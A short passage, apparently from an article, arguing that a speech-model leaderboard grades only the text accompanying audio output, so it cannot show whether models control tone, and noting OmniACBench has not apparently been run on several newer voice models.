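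These gains show only that the models' words improved, because Scale grades the text that a model produces alongside its speech, even for audio output. A model could therefore top the leaderboard while mumbling, shouting or copying the user's voice. No one appears to have run OmniACBench on Qwen3.8 Omni, GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live to test whether they control their tone any better.
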